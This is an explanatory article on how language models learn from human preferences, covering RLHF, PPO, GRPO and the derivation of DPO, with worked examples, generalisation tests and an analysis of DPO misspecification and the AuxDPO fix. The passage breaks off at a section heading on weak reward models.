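# Direct Preference Optimization and Generalisation: How Language Models Learn from Human Preferences

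## How does a language model learn from human preferences?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. In preference training, which comes later, developers collect human judgements of which of two responses is better and use them to change how the model answers. There are two main ways to do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its classic form, first fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the language model directly on the judgements.

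Either way, the judgements cover only a tiny share of the prompts users will send and the responses the model could give. Generalisation is how training on the judgements changes the model's behaviour beyond those prompts and responses.

Preference training is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, describes it alongside two other methods: imitation of example responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and the subtle qualities that people value but struggle to quantify, and improves capability to a lesser extent.

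### How a response gets its probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words: "learning" may be one token, or two, "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as:

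π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Long responses have very small probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

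The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely. The same parameters produce all of these probabilities, so adjusting them for one response also changes the probabilities of responses that no annotator saw, which leads to both useful and harmful generalisation.

### Why people compare responses

Developers could train a model to copy ideal responses written by people, but writing them is slow and expensive, and no single response is correct for qualities such as tone or politeness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write a good one from scratch. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes further problems with copying. The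 training objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it rewards the model for reproducing weak examples as well as good ones.

Annotators could give responses numerical scores instead of writing their own, but they would all have to use the scale in the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that in some domains people could give comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning.

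The basic unit of data is a preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's response is only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advises the user to check a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator chose GPT-4's response.

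The pair doesn't record why people preferred the chosen response. That response is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and training on this pair alone could push a model towards any of those qualities. Only other pairs, in which the qualities don't all occur in the same response, can show which one people wanted. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

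### Classic RLHF, step by step

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators write example responses, and training raises the probability of each one by minimising −log π(y | x), averaged over the examples. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this step when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The policy starts as the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model usually serves as the reference model, written π₀ here.

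Next, models generate several responses to each prompt and annotators compare them. To convert comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. With y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the reward, it states that

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

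The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and a two-point difference raises this to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

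To build an explicit reward model, developers typically take a copy of the SFT model and swap its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, for one that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the chosen response scores far lower.

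This loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 points to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change the loss, so the pairs don't determine a reward's absolute level or how rewards compare across prompts. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by hand, giving the human-written demonstrations an average score of zero. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs that overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping every pair from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

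In the last stage the policy writes responses to a further set of prompts, which need no human labels, and training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] over responses drawn from the policy. If the policy gives a response ten times the probability the reference model does, the penalty for that response is about 2.3β. A smaller β leaves the policy more room to move away from where it began and towards high scores.

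Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of responses, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for generalisation, because the reward model is only an estimate fitted to limited data. Optimising the policy too strongly against it leads to over-optimisation, in which scores rise while true quality falls.

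### PPO and GRPO

Early RLHF systems maximised the objective with PPO, a method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). In each round, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete response. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect from each point in the response. The advantage is the outcome minus this estimate, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits the size of the step by removing any benefit from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in the direction that the advantage favours. In the original tests on simulated robots, the version with clipping averaged 0.82 on a scale where random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1.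 The version without any limit or penalty averaged −0.39.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function, a network often as large as the policy. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and each receives a score. Subtracting the group's average from a response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the advantage for every token in that response. If four responses score 1, 1, 3 and 3, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update then clips as PPO does, with the KL penalty placed directly in the loss. GRPO can do without an estimated reward model only where a rule, such as a check on a mathematical answer, supplies the scores, although Zeng and colleagues remark that it needs none. On open-ended prompts, something must still score the responses.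 *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that GRPO brought a model closer to human preferences and improved its benchmark results.

### From Atari games to DPO

Before RLHF was applied to language models, Christiano and colleagues used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment, and about an hour of it was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. The researchers kept gathering comparisons as the agents changed, and found that this stopped them from exploiting weaknesses in the reward learned from those comparisons.

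Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, using a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to many kinds of instructions. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT then made RLHF widely known.

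The method took a lot of computation and was easy to get wrong. Reinforcement learning on the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model had taken about 320 GPU-days. In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, under the same assumptions, a single classification loss on the preference pairs could replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They tested this approach on models of up to 6 billion parameters and listed its behaviour outside the training distribution among the open questions.

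### Four meanings of generalisation

Researchers use the word for several different achievements, and a method can manage one without the others.

The narrowest form of generalisation is ranking unseen pairs correctly. Researchers hold back some labelled pairs and count how often the chosen response gets the higher score; guessing would be right 50% of the time. A DPO-trained policy has no separate scorer, but its probabilities define a score that researchers can test in the same way. The result depends on which pairs they hold back. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on, so they had learned something more general than the tastes of particular people. Disagreement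 among annotators limits how accurate such predictions can be, and 70% may be close to the best possible.

A reward model can also be nearly as accurate as people on average and still make a systematic error. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. Their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training a policy against such a model therefore encourages wordier summaries.

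Producing better responses than those in the data is a different task, because the policy must write text that nobody has compared. Researchers commonly measure this by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed alternative, such as the human-written reference or the chosen response for the same prompt. They don't need a judge when they have built a task with a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues did this with film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and plotting the reward each policy achieved against its KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting both matters because a policy may gain only a little reward by moving far from the reference model.

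Testing whether a model performs well on new kinds of prompt requires a domain shift between training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues ran a weaker test, evaluating InstructGPT on prompts from customers who were absent from the training data but asked for much the same things. Stiennon and colleagues gave news articles to a policy they had trained on Reddit posts, and it did almost as well as a model of similar size trained on news summaries. The policy's summaries were about half as long as the other model's, which made them hard to compare directly, so the researchers had people rate each summary on a seven-point scale and compared the ratings at similar lengths.

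Finally, a model may show a trained behaviour in settings where it was never trained to do so. This is measured by how often the behaviour occurs, regardless of the response's overall quality. InstructGPT's training data were more than 96% English, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. This is suggestive evidence at best, because the training data contained a few such prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues tried examples without measuring how often the behaviour occurred. A stronger test would check that the behaviour is missing from the training data for the new setting and compare its frequency there before and after preference training.

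### What a win rate can hide

Since human judges are slow and expensive, many studies use another language model to choose the better response. Rafailov and colleagues checked this practice on summaries of Reddit posts by comparing GPT-4's judgments with people's. With a simple prompt, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points. With a second prompt, they also asked which was more concise. In every comparison, one of the two summaries came from the best version of the PPO policy.

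| Policy under test | GPT-4, simple instruction | GPT-4, concise instruction | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, sampled with high randomness | 13% | 12% | 17% |

All the judges ranked the policies in the same order, but DPO appeared to lose to PPO or beat it depending on the instruction given to GPT-4. With the simple instruction, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

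The same study found that GPT-4 agreed with individual people on 67% to 70% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). Similar agreement rates do not guarantee an accurate win rate, because human disagreements may partly cancel out over many comparisons, while a judge's consistent leaning shifts the whole win rate. GPT-4 gave every policy a lower win rate than people did, by 4 to 16 points. These results cover one judge from 2023 on one task, so we cannot use them to estimate how large the errors of current judges are.

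Human judgments also need careful interpretation. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that length explained about a third of their larger human-feedback model's advantage over the imitation-trained version. After they controlled for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. A win rate also depends on the opponent and counts narrow and decisive wins equally. If the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, a high win rate may show only that the policy has learned that model's preferences.

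## How does DPO remove the reward model?

The last stage of classic RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. In theory, a short formula gives this policy exactly for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which let them train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

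### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and any reward r. With the KL divergence written out, classic RLHF maximises

average of ( r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] )

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

average of log( π(y | x) / [ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets. That expression isn't a probability distribution, because its values for the different responses don't add up to one. Dividing each value by their sum, Z, solves the problem:

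Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy affects only the KL term, because Z(x) is determined by the reference model, the reward and β. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1.

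| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the optimal probability to the reference probability. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2, but subtracting its KL divergence of 1.61 would leave 0.39. The reference model gets an average reward of 0.7 with no KL penalty. The optimal policy gets an average reward of 1.35 with a KL penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03.

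B becomes slightly less likely, although its reward is above the reference model's average of 0.7. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.027 here. Even a perfectly trained policy can therefore lower the probability of a response that people chose over A.

The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits to Korbak and colleagues. The reference model is the prior, the reward divided by β acts as the log-likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

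Reinforcement learning researchers knew the formula before DPO, but they couldn't easily use it to train a language model because computing Z means adding up a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

### Why Z cancels

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

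The unknown Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, so β log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( β log[ π*(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π*(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

In the example, the log-ratios are the original rewards minus 1.027. C's log-ratio is still 2 above A's, which corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer C. Z also cancels when annotators rank several responses to one prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of the loss for that case. It would not cancel if annotators compared responses to different prompts, since each prompt has its own Z.

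Rafailov and colleagues proved that a reward written this way can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the rewards 0, 1, 2 and the rewards 100, 101, 102 are interchangeable. Among all the sets of rewards that differ only by such a constant, exactly one equals β times a log-ratio, which here is −1.027, −0.027, 0.973. This result doesn't account for the limits of a real network. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that the log-ratio is a poorly calibrated reward where the reference probability is very small.

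### The loss and its gradient

DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π. The policy's implicit reward is

r̂(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

and training minimises, on average over the preference pairs,

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

This is the same loss that developers use to fit an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss on any pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If people sometimes disagree, the loss stays above zero even at the optimum. In the example, people choose A over C 12% of the time, so the optimal policy's average loss on that comparison is 0.37.

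The gradient shows how a pair changes the model. It gives the direction in which adjusting the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way:

gradient = −β × average of w × ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

w = σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) )

Each step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down. The weight w sets the strength of the push. It equals the probability, under the current implicit reward, that people prefer the rejected response. At the start, w is 0.5 for every pair. It falls to 0.12 once the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 0.88 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly.

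Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times. The researchers attributed this to lowering probabilities without constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a method without the weight can keep improving its objective by making rejected responses ever less likely, regardless of the effect on the rest of the model's text. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the implicit reward of the chosen response rises further above that of the rejected one.

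### What β does

In the formula for the best policy, β controls how strongly rewards change the reference probabilities. Changing it in the three-response example gives:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 0.429 | 0.315 | 0.256 |

A smaller β moves more probability to C, and a very large one leaves the policy almost where it started.

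The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty. Instead, β determines how much the policy's probabilities must change to produce a given difference in implicit reward. To express an 88% preference, the implicit rewards must differ by 2, and the log-ratios by 2/β. With β at 1, the policy must multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 7. With the value of 0.5 that Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, the factor is 55, and with their usual value of 0.1 it is about 485 million. Even that factor is a modest change per token in a long response, at about 22% per token when spread over the 100 tokens of one response. Practitioners try a wide range of values, and the experiments in *Pre-DPO* (2025) included a search from 0.005 to 1.

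These calculations describe the end point of perfect training, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. β also multiplies the gradient, so it affects how fast the policy moves. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed that β's effects on the end point and on speed oppose each other. At a fixed learning rate, the policy barely moved from the reference model when β was very small, moved furthest at an intermediate value, and moved less again at larger ones. Runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in KL divergence. The common advice that a smaller β allows more movement can therefore fail in practice, and researchers need to measure how far a policy has moved rather than infer it from β or the loss curve.

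The KL constraint also works differently in the two methods. PPO applies it as a penalty on the responses the policy generates at each stage of training. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimum, and suggest that this makes DPO overfit more easily.

### What DPO saves

PPO normally keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities for all the pairs in advance and then unload it. In *Lecture 6* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says this saves about half of peak memory.

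DPO also avoids having to generate new responses one token at a time during training, which makes PPO slow. It trains on existing responses, and a model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing text in parallel. The loss takes a few lines of code.

Developers still need preference pairs and a suitable reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the reference model to generate the responses that annotators compare. Many developers instead reuse public datasets, whose responses come from other models. If the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference model, so that the reference model is closer to the source of the data.

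DPO remains in use because it requires few resources. Among models released in 2025, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 as trained with DPO, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as trained with a mixture that includes it. Lambert regards DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one, and says most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

### When DPO and classic RLHF give the same policy

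Both methods start from the same objective, but this doesn't guarantee that they end with the same policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that they do when both use the same pairs and reference model and the following conditions hold:

- **The reward and policy classes match.** Any policy defines a reward for a response, namely the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The rewards that the explicit reward model can represent must be exactly those that the available policies can define in this way.
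- **The model can represent the optimum.** Of all conceivable policies, the one with the lowest DPO loss must be among those the language model can represent. The same must hold for the loss without a reference model.
- **Optimisation is exact.** The reward model fits the pairs as well as its class allows, reinforcement learning finds the true maximum, and DPO reaches its lowest possible loss.

Swamy and colleagues also set β to 1 to simplify the proof. Fitting an explicit reward model and minimising the DPO loss are the same statistical problem, because both estimate the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. If the two classes match, both produce the same rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt. Reinforcement learning must then find the best policy for those rewards, whereas the DPO-trained policy is already the best policy for its implicit reward.

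For instance, with enough comparisons of A, B and C, a reward model would learn scores one point apart, which reinforcement learning would turn into probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. DPO would look for a policy whose log-ratios are one point apart, and only those same probabilities meet that condition.

The theorem holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, both methods fit the same wrong model and make the same error. The theorem also holds for any number of preference pairs. With few pairs, though, many policies may fit equally well. The theorem then establishes only that the two methods have the same set of best policies, and two training runs could still end at different policies in that set.

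*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) supports the main result with a different argument. With unlimited data, exact optimisation and no misspecification, both methods perform as well as the optimal policy, but their performance can differ when the model cannot represent that policy. Swamy and colleagues themselves found a performance gap in experiments designed to match their assumptions closely.

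The derivation doesn't require the optimal policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. When β is 5 in the example, people prefer C to A 88% of the time, yet the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.429 and C only 0.256. The formula still recovers the 88% preference, because five times the difference between their log-ratios is still 2. Yang and colleagues are right to be concerned that a policy can satisfy the DPO loss while still favouring responses that people reject. But the optimal policy for classic RLHF also favours A here, because the penalty for leaving a reference model that strongly favours A outweighs the gain in reward.

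### Reading DPO token by token

The derivation treats a whole response as one choice. Since a response's probability is a product over its tokens, however, the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

β log[ π(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far) ]

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) explains what these terms mean by deriving DPO again with each token as a separate step. In reinforcement learning terms, the value V* of an unfinished response is the highest total a policy can achieve on average from that point on, counting future rewards and the KL penalty. Q* is the corresponding total if the policy writes a particular token next. The best policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Q*/β). A language model also computes its probabilities by exponentiating a score for each token, called a logit, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Its logits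 can therefore be read as the Q* values for some reward.

At the optimum, each token's term equals the token's reward, plus the value of the text after it, minus the value of the text before it. Suppose response A begins with "No", while B and C both begin with "Yes" and differ in their second and final word. All the reward comes at the end, and β is 1 again.

The value at the start is log Z, or 1.027. It rises to 1.523 after "Yes", because C is still possible and A is not, so the term for "Yes" is the difference, 0.496. C's final word brings a reward of 2, so its term is 2 − 1.523 = 0.477. B's final word brings a reward of 1, so its term is 1 − 1.523 = −0.523. Adding the terms gives 0.973 for C and −0.027 for B, as before. The values in the middle of a response cancel in the sum, so the only value left is the one at the start, which drops out of a comparison between two responses just as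 Z did.

In principle, then, DPO can assign credit to individual tokens even though annotators judge only whole responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained on the Reddit summaries. One post concerned an applicant who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. They changed a correct summary to describe an offer of 250,000 for a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors. They presented this as a qualitative observation and called for larger studies.

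They also tested the theory's implication that searching for a high-probability response under a DPO-trained policy amounts to searching for a high-reward one. They used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial responses at once. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpreted as over-optimisation of the implicit reward.

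Xiao and colleagues criticise DPO for penalising an entire output when a long chain of reasoning contains one mistake. This is partly right, because the gradient applies the same weight, w, to every token in a pair. But when both responses begin with identical text, the upward and downward pushes on that text cancel exactly, so training acts only on what follows. After the responses diverge, the model can learn to separate a mistake from the sound reasoning around it only from other pairs in which similar reasoning appears without the mistake.

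## When do DPO and classic RLHF reach different policies?

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, DPO and classic RLHF both reach the best policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the best policy. Real networks may not meet these conditions. The formula for the best policy sets a separate probability for every possible response to every prompt, and a network with a few billion parameters cannot produce every such combination of probabilities. A model is misspecified when it cannot represent its target, whether that is the true reward or the best policy. The two methods can then reach different policies, and which one does better depends largely on which model is misspecified.

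### DPO fits the most common pairs

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse DPO with unlimited preference pairs that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They also assume perfect optimisation, so neither noisy labels nor poor training can explain a failure. Under these conditions, they prove that DPO chooses the policy that minimises

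sum over pairs of n × KL( p* ‖ p̂ )

Here p* is the true probability that people prefer one response in the pair to the other, p̂ is the same probability according to the policy's implicit reward, and n is the number of times the pair appears in the data. The result follows because the average DPO loss on a pair equals this KL divergence plus a term that depends only on p*, which training cannot change.

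If an available policy's implicit reward matches the true reward, every KL term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If no policy fits all the pairs, DPO gives up accuracy on rare pairs to fit common ones. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express, with the counts determining which reward in that set results.

Classic RLHF also fits its reward model to the pairs, but a reward model that can represent the true reward does not have to sacrifice accuracy on some pairs to gain it on others. Trade-offs arise later, when reinforcement learning searches for the best policy the model can represent. At that stage, a response's weight depends on how often the policy produces it, not on how often it appears in the data.

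### A three-response example

Gopalan and colleagues show the effect with one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single adjustable number, θ. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is the best and the third is the worst. The policy's probabilities are proportional to

(e^θ, e^−θ, 1)

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. The policy's implicit rewards, apart from a shared constant, are βθ, −βθ and 0. The third response therefore always scores halfway between the other two, whereas its true reward is below both. No value of θ can fit all three comparisons:

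| Pair | True reward difference | Difference the policy can express | Value of βθ that fits exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minus third | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| First minus second | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| Second minus third | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

Only the comparison between the first and third responses favours a positive θ, but it outweighs the other two comparisons if it is common enough. If it appears ten times as often as each of the others, the DPO loss is lowest at βθ = 0.40, so θ is 0.1 when β is 4.

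| θ | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.301 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 2.035 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 |

DPO has made the best response the least likely and reduced the expected reward from 2 to 1.968. A step of the same size in the opposite direction would have raised it to 2.035. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of people's preferences. Missing responses don't explain the failure either, because the reference model produces all three equally often.

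With the same β, a reward model that can represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1 learns them regardless of the counts. Reinforcement learning then settles at θ ≈ −0.14, with an expected reward of about 2.05. In general, classic RLHF with an accurate reward and exact optimisation cannot reduce the expected reward below that of the reference model. The reference model is an available policy with no KL penalty, so any policy that replaces it must have at least as high an expected reward.

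The direction of DPO's error depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. If every other pair appears 5 times, θ becomes positive when the pair of first and third responses appears at least 19 times. Gopalan and colleagues found that with equal counts and β = 1, DPO moved to θ = −0.43 and raised the expected reward to 2.17.

However, balancing the pairs doesn't always fix the problem. If the reference model has θ = 2, training on equal counts still lowers θ by 0.43, and the expected reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87. The reference model already gives the first response a probability of 0.87, and lowering θ moves most of the lost probability to the third response, which is the worst. The direction in which θ should move depends on the policy's current probabilities, which the DPO loss doesn't take into account.

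### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number, δ, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) + δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻) )

Without a restriction, the δ values could explain all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises them unless they satisfy

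average of δ(y) ∇ log π₀(y | x) = 0

with the average taken over responses from the reference model. This condition comes from an approximation to classic RLHF for large β, when the policy stays close to the reference model. Under that approximation, adding such a δ to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the policy can safely ignore it.

In the three-response example, the condition requires the first two responses to have equal δ values. The true rewards then split in only one way, apart from a shared constant:

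(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The first part is an implicit reward with βθ = −0.5, and the second is δ. Together they fit every pair perfectly, so the counts no longer matter. In numerical tests, Gopalan and colleagues obtained θ = −0.50 with both balanced and unbalanced counts. That is the large-β answer, but the tests match β = 1, for which the exact RLHF optimum is about −0.99. AuxDPO moved in the right direction but covered only half the distance to that optimum. At β = 4, the large-β answer of −0.125 is much closer to the exact optimum of −0.143.

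The researchers then tested AuxDPO on language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each. They turned it into preference pairs by labelling the correct answer as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. They trained some models on 80% of these pairs and others on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. IPO and DPOP are existing variants of DPO. The table gives the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly:

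| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |

AuxDPO's lead over DPO was larger when the training and test data differed. In a separate test of whether models scored chosen responses above rejected ones, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The contrast was sharpest for Qwen3 0.6B, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. DPO lowered its accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

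These results are good evidence that AuxDPO can improve on DPO, but weaker evidence about why. Gopalan and colleagues didn't train a classic RLHF model for comparison, so the experiments don't show that AuxDPO came closer to the RLHF policy. The extra numbers could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing mislabelled pairs. The penalty also depends on an average over the reference model's responses, but AuxDPO estimates that average from the responses in the dataset, and those in UltraFeedback came from other models.

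A further experiment supports the misspecification account more directly. When the researchers trained only a small part of the network, which limits the policies it can represent, AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO. It also used far more memory, occupying 82 GiB on most of the GPUs that trained the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### When the reward model is too weak

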